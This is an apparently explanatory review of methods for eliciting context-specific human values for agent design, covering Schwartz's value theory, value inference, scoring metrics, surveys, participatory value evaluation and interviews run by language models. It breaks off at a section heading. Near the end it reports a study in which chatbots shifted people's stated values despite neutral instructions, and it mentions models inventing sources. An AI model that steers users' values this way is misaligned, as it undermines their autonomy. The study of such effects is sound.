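# Eliciting Context-Specific Human Values from Stakeholders and Text for Agent Design

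## What values are and what an agent's designer needs to know about them

Value elicitation means finding out which values matter to people in a particular setting, what they mean by those values there, and how they rank them. Designers of software agents (programs that pursue goals with some independence from their users) need this information because an agent can take human values into account only once someone has put them into a form it can compute with. Psychologists have measured values with questionnaires for decades. More recently, computer scientists have added methods that use written opinions, observed choices, and the reasons people give for their choices.

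Suppose a town council commissions an agent to advise it on local energy policy. The agent must recommend wind turbines on a nearby ridge, solar panels on public roofs or a long contract to buy power from elsewhere. The council's brief asks for an agent that respects human values, which is too vague to build from. Turbines would make the town less dependent on outside suppliers but would spoil a view that residents care about. The contract may be cheapest this winter but leave households exposed to higher prices later. Each option serves something that somebody values, so the designer has to know which concerns to represent, how to measure them and whose ranking to use when they conflict. There are hundreds of ethics guidelines for AI, but they seldom settle these questions. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* that the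 guidelines too often describe values in non-specific language and leave each developer to interpret it.

### Values, value systems and value-aware agents

A value is an abstract goal or standard, such as freedom or safety, that people use to justify choices and can rank against other values. A value system is a set of values and how a person or group ranks or weights them. Two residents may both care about energy independence and the landscape but still disagree about wind turbines because they weight those values differently.

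Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, represent a value system as a set of weights. A separate function, which they call the grounding, measures how well an outcome serves each value, and the weighted sum gives the outcome's overall worth to that person. Suppose the turbines score 0.9 for independence and 0.2 for landscape, and the rooftop panels score 0.5 and 0.8. For a resident with weights of 0.7 for independence and 0.3 for landscape, the turbines total 0.69 and the panels 0.59. For a resident with the opposite weights, the totals are 0.41 and 0.71, so the panels are now the better option even though neither project's scores have changed.

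A value-aware agent represents values explicitly and uses them in its decisions. *Awareness in robotics* (2024) compares this awareness to that of firefighters, who know a building's layout, who is inside and what is burning. A value-aware system similarly represents the values and norms that bear on its situation. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the agent explicitly represent what its values mean in operation and be able to judge the state of its environment by them. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) also requires the system to identify and understand a person's value system, abide by it, and use it to explain its own behaviour and that of others. A program that had only learned to imitate the council's past decisions would meet neither definition, even if it gave sensible advice.

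The idea grew out of European research on multiagent systems, in which agents act in a shared environment, and on the norms that regulate such environments. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) sorts agents by what they can do with a norm. Norm-unaware agents comply only because an outside authority makes them. Norm-aware agents can decide whether to comply by weighing their goals against the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. Value-aware agents can also help create and revise norms because they can reason about which values a norm supports.

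At the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, gave this reasoning a formal shape. They treat a value as a preference between states of the world. For a given person and a given value, a number from −1 to 1 records how much better or worse one state is than another; someone who values equality between men and women gives a positive number to a move from unequal pay to equal pay. A norm changes which states can follow which. Its alignment with a value is then an average over every step of every path that the norm leaves open:

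alignment = (sum of the preferences over all steps) ÷ (number of steps)

If a rule requiring solar panels on new public buildings led to three steps with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 for energy independence, its alignment with that value would be 0.2, the mean of the three scores. This calculation needs the scores, but Sierra and colleagues left the general function that would supply them to future work. Montes and colleagues say their proposal is agnostic about elicitation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn groundings and weights from behaviour, but they too start from an existing list of value labels.

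The European Innovation Council's project page, *VALAWAI*, lists a European contribution of about €3.9 million for work on value-aware AI in social media, social robots and medical decision-making, coordinated by Spain's national research council. A workshop series on value engineering began in 2023, and VALE 2026's *Value Engineering in AI (VALE Track)* announced the fourth workshop for August 2026 in Bremen.

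### Schwartz's theory

Most of these researchers use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's concept of a value. Schwartz (2022) lists six features that all values share. Values are beliefs tied to feelings. They refer to desirable goals, and they apply across situations, whereas norms and attitudes usually concern specific actions or objects. People use them as standards for judging actions, policies, other people and events. Each person ranks them by importance and acts according to the relative importance of all the values relevant to the action. A designer therefore needs to know how people rank their values as well as which values they hold. Schwartz adds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions and notice them mainly when an action would serve one value at the expense of another. Answers to questions that don't present such a conflict may therefore be less reliable.

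The theory distinguishes ten basic values by the goal behind each. Schwartz derives them from people's needs as biological organisms, the requirements of coordinated social life, and what groups need to survive and do well. Conformity, for instance, derives from the need for people who live together to hold back impulses that would hurt others.

The values form a circle in which neighbouring values have similar motivations and opposite values tend to conflict. *Basic Human Values*, an earlier overview by Schwartz, gives the examples that seeking personal success fits well with seeking power but may get in the way of helping others, and that seeking novelty undermines keeping old customs. The circle can be summarized as two broad oppositions: openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement)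 against self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

This arrangement implies that if an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Schwartz tested the theory on more than 35,000 European Social Survey respondents, who had said whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated with universalism and hedonism, and disagreement with conformity and tradition, as the theory predicts.

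Schwartz had always held that the circle of values is a continuum and that the borders between the ten values are partly arbitrary. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) therefore divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

| Value in the list of ten | What it aims at | Values in the list of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Self-direction–thought; self-direction–action |
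| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Power–dominance; power–resources; face (bordering on security) |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Security–personal; security–societal |
| Conformity | Restraint of actions that upset others or break norms | Conformity–rules; conformity–interpersonal |
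| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition; humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Benevolence–caring; benevolence–dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Universalism–concern; universalism–nature; universalism–tolerance |

The finer division can reveal differences that a single score for security would hide. The 2012 paper reports a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety did not predict it at all.

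To test the new list, Schwartz and colleagues gave a questionnaire with three items per value to 6,059 people in ten countries. The answers distinguished the 19 values and largely matched their predicted order. All participants came from convenience samples, and 3,909 were university students. Such samples are acceptable for testing how values relate to one another but are a poor basis for saying what any nation values most. In more than half of the analyses of an older questionnaire, protecting nature changed places with benevolence. Schwartz and colleagues call the position of protecting nature on the circle uncertain, which is directly relevant to the energy case.

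### General lists and context-specific values

Schwartz's values are general values, meant to apply across cultures and situations, so it is hard for a designer to apply them to a particular decision. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) considers the theory a good starting point but too abstract to link values directly to behaviour. It gives the example of a factory that pollutes a region but also brings it jobs. Both defenders and opponents of the factory can appeal to the good of the community, so an agent that knew only that the residents rank self-transcendence highly could argue for either side.

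*What values should an agent align with?* (Liscio, van der Meer et al., 2022) proposes context-specific values, which are applicable and defined within one context. For example, privacy applies to sharing information on social media, while physical health probably does not. Privacy also has a more specific meaning there. In general it may mean being left alone, but on social media it means control over how far others collect, process and pass on information about oneself.

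Other work also shows that the meaning of a value depends on context. Montes and colleagues observe that gender equality means equal recognition in pay and career advancement at work, and an even division of chores at home. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) reports a case from uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, so that nobody would keep asking for help without offering any. This definition did not suit a community that supported older people, because its older members mostly asked for help and were not expected to volunteer. That community understood fairness as sharing the work evenly among the helpers. Code written for the first community would have penalised the older members of the second.

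Priorities also shift with context. Liscio and colleagues give the hypothetical example of someone who ranks freedom above safety in general but safety above freedom during a pandemic. A ranking that a person gave in one setting may therefore be wrong for an agent to use in another.

In the energy case, the designer could ask residents to choose between security and self-direction, or between landscape preservation and energy independence. Liscio and colleagues conjectured that laypeople would find the second choice easier and that decision-makers would learn more from it. They built Axies, a method that helps people find context-specific values in a collection of opinions, partly to test how lists of these values compare with lists of general ones.

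One strength of general lists is the evidence behind them. Schwartz found support for the circular structure in samples from 67 nations. Researchers in 18 countries also added items for values that they thought the survey might be missing, and the added items behaved like existing ones without revealing any new basic value. By April 2012, the three main articles on the theory had drawn more than 8,200 citations, so researchers can compare a new result obtained with the list with many others. A new list made for one town lacks this evidence. No one knows whether its items mean the same thing to different groups of residents, and its results are hard to compare with those from another town.

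The context-specific list is better for making the decision, because an agent can measure energy independence but has no obvious way to measure self-direction in a power contract. The general list is still useful as a check. If nothing in residents' comments falls under tradition or security, either those values do not matter here or the people who hold them did not take part, and the designer should find out which.

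### From a list to a group's priorities

Drawing up the list is the first of three steps in what *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) calls value inference.

1. *Value identification* asks which values are relevant to the context. It takes in behavioural data, meaning records of what people there have done and said, and it produces a value list.
2. *Value system estimation* asks how each person ranks the values on that list. It takes in the list and the person's own behavioural data, and it produces one value system per person.
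3. *Value system aggregation* asks what the group's priorities are. It takes in the individual value systems and produces one group value system, or several where people cluster around different rankings.

For the town, identification might yield three values: energy independence, landscape preservation and affordability. Estimation would then produce a ranking of these values for each resident. Aggregation would combine the residents' rankings into one for the council, or perhaps two if people in the village under the ridge rank the values differently from people in the town centre. Each step depends on the results of the one before. If identification misses residents' worries about noise, estimation will attribute their objections to another value, most likely landscape, and no method of aggregation can correct the mistake.

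Liscio and colleagues imagine such a case, in which Amber takes part in a consultation on Covid-19 rules and her estimated value system looks very different from that of society. The list of values may lack one she holds, the software may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute that she and society differ, which throws doubt on the aggregation. Each explanation would require the designers to revisit a different step. Liscio and colleagues want Amber to help identify the right explanation by answering specific questions, such as why she voted for a certain proposal, because they doubt that software alone can infer values that people often hold without being aware of them. They acknowledge that their own earlier work falls short of this standard, because it drew on stakeholders' opinions but relied on a small group of experts to identify the values.

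### Actions and justifications as evidence

Behavioural data are either actions (what a person chose or did) or justifications (the reasons the person gives for them). Questionnaires supply neither, and Liscio and colleagues warn that asking people directly about their priorities often produces incomplete, hypothetical answers that do not match what they do in real life.

People's actions are real evidence of their values, but one action usually fits several values. Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, using simulated players of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A proposer who offers half may care about fairness, follow a norm of equal splits or fear a refusal. The paper describes estimation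 from behaviour alone as "not a straightforward task". Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms that infer from behaviour the rewards a person seems to be pursuing, has the same problem because many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note.

A justification can narrow down which value underlies a preference. Liscio and colleagues took their examples from a Dutch consultation on relaxing Covid-19 measures, in which one participant wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again. That preference could rest on freedom, family ties or health. The participant's justification, "Loneliness and isolation are a bigger killer than Corona," makes health the most likely value, and mental health in particular. But many people give no reason, and some give the one that sounds best. When a person's choice and reason point to different values,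 a method needs a rule for choosing between them.

### Scoring detectors and annotators

A large consultation produces far more written justifications than a designer can read. Much of the research therefore concerns value detection, which means automatically identifying the values a text refers to. Researchers hold contests on this task and report results with a few standard scores.

For example, a human annotator might judge that 20 of 100 comments from residents refer to security. A program might mark 25 of the comments as referring to security, 15 of them correctly.

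*Precision* is the share of the program's marks that are correct, here 15 out of 25, or 0.60. *Recall* is the share of the relevant comments that the program found, here 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The *F1-score* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75), or 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a program scores poorly if either its precision or its recall is low. A program that marked all 100 comments would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average of those is 0.60, but the F1-score is 0.33. Accuracy would be even more misleading, because the first program labels 85 of the 100 comments correctly and a program that marked nothing would still label 80 correctly.

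Each value has its own F1-score, and the way of averaging them matters. Suppose tradition occurs in only 4 comments, and the program marks 6 and gets 1 right, for an F1-score of 0.20. The macro-average, which counts both values equally, is 0.43. The micro-average, which pools all the marks before calculating, is 0.58 because the more common value has more weight. A detector can therefore have a decent micro-average and still be nearly useless for rare values.

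All these scores treat the human labels as correct, so it matters how much people agree on them. If a second annotator replaces the program and the counts stay the same, both people mark 15 comments, neither marks 70, and they differ on 15. They agree on 85% of the comments, but some of that agreement is due to chance. One marks 25% of the comments and the other 20%, so if each had placed those marks at random, both would mark 5% (0.25 × 0.20) and neither would mark 60% (0.75 × 0.80), and they would agree on 65% by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieve, which here is (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or 0.57. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

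*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. The two people differ on 15% of the comments. Their 200 judgements together contain 45 marks and 155 blanks, and two judgements drawn at random from that pool would differ about 35% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.35, which is again 0.57. The two measures give nearly the same result in a case this simple, but alpha can also be used with any number of annotators, skipped comments and graded scales. Klaus Krippendorff advised relying only on data that reach 0.80 and drawing no more than tentative conclusions from anything between 0.667 and 0.80. By that rule, the two annotators' labels for security are too unreliable even for tentative conclusions.

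How much people agree with each other also affects how to interpret a program's score. Because the counts are the same, scoring one annotator against the other gives an F1-score of 0.67, the same as the program's. On comments like these, a detector that scores 0.67 agrees with the reference labels about as well as a second person would. One that scored 0.90 against a single annotator might have scored higher partly because it had learned that annotator's habits.

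## Asking stakeholders through surveys, workshops and interviews

The most direct way to find out what people value is to ask them. Designers can use a standard questionnaire, a workshop, an online consultation or an interview, but the methods that reach more people usually give less detail. A questionnaire can go to tens of thousands of people, but they only rate values that a psychologist chose in advance. A workshop lets a dozen people name values in their own words. More recently, researchers have used language models as interviewers, hoping to get the detail of a conversation from as many people as a survey reaches.

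### Value questionnaires

The Schwartz Value Survey lists each value with a short gloss, as in "equality (equal opportunity for all)". Respondents rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Shahin, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering*, count 58 such items.

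Many people find it hard to rate abstract words, so Schwartz later wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which consists of short descriptions of imaginary people. One item in the current version reads "It is important to him to form his views independently." Respondents rate how much this person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The item measures self-direction of thought, but the respondent never sees that term. The questionnaire has 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values.

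The raw ratings need correcting because some people rate everything highly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, follow Schwartz's advice and subtract each person's mean rating over all the items from their mean for each value. If a resident's overall mean is 4.5, and the means for societal security and independent action are 5.5 and 4.0, the corrected scores are +1.0 and −0.5. A neighbour who rated every item one point lower would have the same priorities and get the same corrected scores. However, the corrected scores must sum to roughly zero, so when one value's score rises the others fall, even if the person cares about those other values as much as before.

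Questionnaires are cheap, and they can be short if the designer needs only a rough profile. Rahman and colleagues divided the 57 portraits into three sets of 19, each with one portrait per value, and gave all three to 100 people. For the four broad groups of values on Schwartz's circle, scores from a single set had correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 with scores from the full questionnaire. They did not use the short sets to measure the 19 values individually, which would have relied on one item per value.

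The main objection for an agent's designer is that the list of values is fixed. A resident who cares most about the view of the ridge can express this only through items on nature or tradition, and no item concerns energy independence. The answers are also hypothetical, because respondents can rate one value highly without giving up anything on another.

Some designers therefore ask people about the planned system and translate the answers into values themselves. Iqbal, Taveter and colleagues did this in *Identifying human values from goal models* (2023) for Pharaon, a European project on digital care for older people. Project partners had gathered requirements through workshops, interviews and questionnaires. They arranged the requirements in diagrams that show what the system should do, what qualities it should have and how each user should feel. In the Italian diagram, for example, managing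 health should make the older person feel empowered and the family caregiver feel informed.

Five analysts then matched the feelings to Schwartz's values. In six diagrams they found nine of the ten basic values, and almost 45% of the matches fell under security or self-direction. They had to consider each person's role, since an older person and a caregiver need to feel informed about different things. The analysts settled their disagreements by discussion, so the labels are their joint interpretation of what stakeholders wanted. A designer would do well to check such labels with the older people and caregivers before using them.

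### Value sensitive design

Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington developed value sensitive design from the 1990s onward as a way to consider values throughout the design of a technology. Its practitioners identify who is affected and which values may be at stake (conceptual work), question and observe those people (empirical work), and examine how particular features help or hinder the values (technical work).

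Its best-known distinction is between direct stakeholders, who use a system, and indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. In the energy case, the direct stakeholders are the council officers who consult the agent, and the indirect stakeholders include the people who would live beside the turbines. A survey of the agent's users would miss those residents.

Designers can help people think about a technology's future effects by writing value scenarios, which are short stories set in a future where many people have used the technology for years. A scenario for the town might describe how the council followed the agent's advice for a decade, and the neighbourhoods that wrote the most comments got solar roofs while the others got turbines. Residents who object to that story may be objecting to unfairness between neighbourhoods, a concern that a question about next year's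 power contract would probably not have raised.

In 2007, while working on a system for sharing code inside a software company, Jessica Miller, Friedman and colleagues added a way to turn answers into design decisions by identifying value dams and value flows. A value dam is a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose, even if they are few, and a value flow is one that many would welcome. If 6% of residents strongly object to an agent reading household meter data and 70% would like it to publish its reasons, then reading the data is a dam and publishing the reasons is a flow. An average rating would hide the 6%, although a few determined opponents can be enough to stop people from adopting a system.

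The result is a list of features to avoid and features to include, which developers can use more easily than a ranking of abstract values. But someone has to decide how many objections make a feature a dam (one to avoid), and there is no formula for this. The work is also slow. Shahin and colleagues reviewed 51 methods for building values into software, of which 31 involve capturing values from stakeholders or other sources. Only 14 of the 51 had even partly automated tools.

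Facilitators also face the difficulty that people rarely put their values into words. In *Elicitation of Situated Values* (2012), Alina Pommeranz and colleagues at Delft University of Technology concluded that stakeholders need support to reflect on their values, and that concrete situations from their own lives prompt this reflection better than general questions do. They called for tools to help stakeholders reflect and communicate the results to designers. For the town, this would mean asking residents about a photograph of the ridge with turbines drawn in before asking them what they value about energy.

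### Participatory Value Evaluation

Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE), a four-step method that Niek Mouter and colleagues developed at Delft, puts many people at once in the concrete situation of a policymaker.

1. Researchers and policymakers draw up a set of policy options, estimate the effects of each and set a constraint, such as a budget or a fixed number of points.
2. Each participant sees the options and their effects on a website and chooses among them within the constraint.
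3. The participant can write a motivation, which is a reason for a choice.
4. Researchers analyse the choices statistically to estimate how much weight participants gave to each effect, and study the motivations to learn why.

Participants have a limited number of points, a constraint that a value questionnaire lacks. Someone who gives points to one option has fewer left for the others, so the answers show what people are willing to give up.

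In spring 2020, about 30,000 people took part in a participatory value evaluation (PVE) on relaxing the Dutch Covid-19 measures (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten, *Public Participation in Crisis Policymaking*, 2021). The eight options included allowing visitors in nursing homes and letting hairdressers and other contact professions go back to work. Participants could see estimates of effects such as deaths, lost income and extra pressure on hospitals. Their choices implied that they valued preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as much as preventing 168 deaths among people over 70. Reopening the contact professions had wide support.

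Participants disliked options that would have lifted the rules for one group only, because they wanted decisions to unite people rather than divide them. A designer listing values could easily omit this one. Participants could state it as a reason, but estimated weights for deaths and income would not have revealed it. Eighty percent of participants called PVE a good way to involve citizens in such decisions.

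The other consultation, which Shannon Spruit and Mouter reported on in 2020, resembles the imagined energy case. It took place in Súdwest-Fryslân, a largely rural municipality in the north of the Netherlands. There, 1,376 residents divided 100 points among six directions for local energy policy, including leadership by the municipality, projects run by residents, leaving matters to the market, and concentrating large-scale generation in a few places.

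A PVE can reach a whole country or a single municipality, but participants still choose among options that someone else wrote. Most participants in the Covid-19 consultation were volunteers rather than members of a representative panel, and volunteers may have stronger views than others. The estimated effects of the options were also uncertain, and a participant who doubts them may choose based on different estimates. A PVE produces choices and reasons but no list of values, so value identification and value estimation are still needed.

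### Starting from conflicts and breakdowns

A PVE works when the policy options are already known. For a machine that will make thousands of small decisions, designers first need to find the situations worth asking about. In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose searching for them in a computer model. The model treats each road user as an agent with goals, beliefs and possible actions, and a self-driving vehicle's goals include the values it should respect. An agent faces a conflict when, given its beliefs, no strategy clearly serves its goals better than every alternative. The developers proceed as follows.

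1. They make rough, cautious assumptions about what stakeholders value.
2. They build a simple model of typical encounters between the vehicle and other road users.
3. They run simulations, or search systematically through the situations the model can reach, to find possible conflicts.
4. They discuss these conflicts with stakeholders, for example by means of animations.
5. They correct the assumptions and the model, then repeat the search and the discussion until both reflect what stakeholders expect.

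Rakow and colleagues give the example of cyclists who feel intimidated when a self-driving vehicle passes too closely. The developers start with a vehicle that gives little weight to a cyclist's comfort, and they model the distance it treats as safe. They then search for cases in which the vehicle obeys the law but still makes the cyclist uncomfortable, and show these cases to stakeholders under different lighting and on different road surfaces. The responses may show that comfort also depends on splashing water, noise and whether the vehicle blocks the way. The developers can use them to define comfort for this setting and list what to measure.

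This approach can reveal situations that nobody has experienced yet. However, the questions are limited by the model. If the developers leave wet roads out of it, splashing may never come up. Rakow and colleagues therefore suggest that stakeholders should also be able to flag bad behaviour once the vehicle is on the road, so that developers can look for the underlying conflict in its logs. The cyclist example is an illustration, not a trial, so designers cannot learn from it how many people or rounds of discussion the method needs.

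When a system is already in use, its users can describe conflicts they have encountered. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) worked with 12 people from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities who used language models as research assistants. Two weeks before a workshop, they gave each participant a diary to record moments when a model's answer did not fit the situation. In each entry, participants described what they had wanted, what went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended.

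The participants then met in four groups for about three hours. They discussed what had happened in their diary entries, why it mattered and which value was at stake. Arzberger and colleagues explained what they meant by a value but gave no list of values, to avoid suggesting answers. Each group chose one problem to solve. In the second half, participants used pictures as metaphors for how they wanted to work with the model, then sketched controls for it.

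Many diary entries described failures that at first seem unrelated to values. Models invented sources, and one participant who asked about movements against slavery got mostly American material. Another, who was planning a study with vulnerable people, got a response claiming that excluding those in a mental health crisis would be untrue to the study's approach. The groups linked such failures to research values, including scientific integrity, reliability and nuance, and to personal values such as sustainability, care and respect. They often wanted the model to be transparent or consistent because this would help them act with integrity themselves. For a designer, this means that a value such as transparency may be only a means to another value on the list.

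The participants also wanted ways to respond besides rewriting a prompt. They proposed a map showing which parts of the world an answer draws on, sliders for trading one value against another, and limits on daily use. Some saw not using the model at all as a legitimate response when it conflicted with their values.

Arzberger and colleagues recruited the 12 participants through personal academic contacts, so the list of values cannot be taken to represent researchers in general. Even with three hours and a facilitator, participants often struggled to derive a value from a bad answer, or a feature from a value. The two researchers who analysed the material discussed their interpretations but, in keeping with their method, did not calculate their level of agreement. The workshops therefore produced detailed descriptions of what values mean but did not measure how common each value is or how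 people rank them.

### Interviews conducted by a language model

A language model can hold thousands of interviews at the same time. Anthropic (2025) tested this on 1,250 professionals with Anthropic Interviewer, a version of its Claude model. The model drafts an interview plan from the research goals, human researchers edit it, and the model then conducts interviews of 10 to 15 minutes, asking follow-up questions based on the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports interviews with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries, held in a single week. Many began by talking about productivity and mentioned things such as time with their families only when the model asked what greater productivity would allow them to do. A questionnaire would probably have recorded only their first answer.

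Self-reports can be inaccurate even in large samples, though. In the test with professionals, 65% described AI's main role in their work as helping them with tasks and 35% as doing tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, the corresponding figures were 47% and 49%. Differences between the two groups of people may explain part of the gap, but the professionals may also have overstated their involvement.

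#### Moral graph elicitation

Unlike these two projects, an earlier one set out to produce values in a form that a machine could use. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) developed moral graph elicitation, in which a chatbot interviews people about one difficult request to an AI system. Participants chose one of three requests. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third is a question about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

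The GPT-4 chatbot first asked what the AI system should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked what good thing lay behind it, what the person had paid attention to in similar choices, or whom they admired for making such choices well. The questions were meant to elicit what Klingefjord and colleagues call attentional policies, the things a person attends to when choosing. Some of these are only practical. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend checks that it is open, but may also look for a place that allows an intimate conversation. Only the second consideration counts as part of a value, because it reflects something the person cares about for its own sake.

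The model then wrote a values card with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of these considerations, which the participant could edit until satisfied. The format separates values that share a name. One card for honesty might list doubts about one's evidence and the line between fact and speculation, while another lists chances to speak sincerely when it feels risky. An agent could act on either list more easily than on the word "honesty".

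Next, the participants compared cards. Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second, perhaps because the first makes clear what was important about the second or balances it against other concerns. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority agreed that the person had, an arrow joined the two cards, labelled with the context, such as "when advising someone in distress". The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.

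Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages, to find the leading values for each context. A value's score rises more when participants judge it wiser than a high-scoring value than a low-scoring one. If participants judge A wiser than B and C wiser than A, both judgements raise C's score, even if nobody compared C with B.

The trial involved 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of them arrived at a card. After duplicates were removed, the graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and the same share thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. About 70% had learned something about other people's values.

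Klingefjord and colleagues also looked for signs that their method would give weight to relevant experience. They found 60 abortion interviews with women who had had or considered an abortion. The most common value in these interviews, "informed autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank order as more judgements came in, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario.

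Participants also saw cards from their own scenario mixed with cards from the other two, and chose the ones that would be wise to apply. They picked cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations, but it could also mean that the cards are less specific to a context than they appear. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, partly because the software had preselected cards that resembled each participant's own value.

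The greatest weakness is that the procedure depends so heavily on one model. GPT-4 asked the questions, worded the cards and wrote stories designed to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's bias could affect the results and that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. The high approval figures don't rule out this influence, since people swayed by the model would probably approve of the result too. Researchers could test for it by giving other participants a story in which the same change runs in the opposite direction. If those participants also called the change wiser, a designer would learn more from the arrow about GPT-4's writing than about people's values.

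#### Do the interviews reveal how people decide?

If an interview captures someone's values, it should help predict what that person does when values conflict. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tests this. A model interviewed 46 adults in writing for about an hour, with ten open questions on different areas of psychology and three to five follow-ups based on the answers. The participants then chose what to do in 25 everyday dilemmas, and another model, GPT-5, tried to predict their choices from the interviews.

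| What the prediction was based on | Average score over the 25 dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among the other participants | 0.407 |
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 0.392 |
| The ten main questions and answers | 0.395 |
| The full interview, including follow-ups | 0.400 |
| The interviewer's summary | 0.388 |

The interviews made no reliable difference. Tailored follow-ups were no better than standard ones, with scores of 0.402 and 0.394 among the 26 people who answered both. When Su and colleagues had another model examine the wrong predictions, it found that in 85% of cases the transcript contained nothing that would have distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The transcripts did help GPT-5 guess people's personality types, so they contained some information about character, but they contained little about how a person would settle a particular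 conflict.

The interview questions covered general areas of a person's life, and the dilemmas came only afterwards, so this result does not rule out every interview by a model. In moral graph elicitation, the conversation starts from the case at hand, as Pommeranz and colleagues would also advise. Designers of an energy agent should not expect an hour of general conversation to reveal whether a resident would accept turbines in exchange for lower bills. They would do better to ask about that choice and then about the reasons for it.

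The interviewer's manner also matters. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) compared how AI interviewers behaved with real and simulated participants. Some systems repeated nearly the same question when an answer was too thin, which frustrated people. Real participants who felt uncomfortable often didn't tell the interviewer but reported it in a survey afterwards. An interviewer that treats silence as consent may therefore keep asking about an uncomfortable subject, such as religion or money. According to *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), recent AI interviewers obtain answers comparable to those from human interviewers at much lower cost. But human interviewers who tried AI-generated questions worried about harmful phrasing, missed nonverbal cues and who would be responsible if someone was harmed. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, reports evidence that follow-up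 questions can deepen answers, but calls for more research on whether such systems can build rapport.

#### Does the model steer the answer?

Rahman and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a conversation with a model can change the values people report. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas in which personal interests conflicted with obligations to others, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner does not want to live. Each participant advised on three different dilemmas, one per round, and filled in one of the 19-item value questionnaires after each. In the second round, 150 participants first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The other 50 read a fixed text, also written by AI, that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The instructions to the models named no values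 and told them not to recommend anything.

After the conversation, participants' priorities had shifted from concern for others towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale, compared with those who had only read the text. The shift was similar for all three models and came mainly from higher ratings of achievement and power. Ratings of concern for others hardly fell, and most of the apparent decline came from subtracting a higher overall mean, the side effect described earlier. By the third round, which involved no AI, the difference from the control group had almost disappeared.

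These models helped participants think through a problem rather than interviewing them about their values, so the size of the effect may differ in an interview. Participants who talked to a model also spent nearly four minutes longer on the task, and the study cannot separate the effect of the conversation from that of the extra time. Still, neutral instructions did not prevent a shift. Participants' opinions of the model did not predict how much they shifted, so asking people whether the interviewer seemed fair is unlikely to reveal the problem.

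A council that used such an interviewer could guard against this with little extra work by asking residents to rank the values before the interview, right after it, and again a few days later. A second group could answer the same questions on a fixed form. If only the interviewed residents changed their rankings, and the rankings changed back within days, the council should not build the agent on those collected right after the interview.

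## Finding a context's values in a collection of opinions

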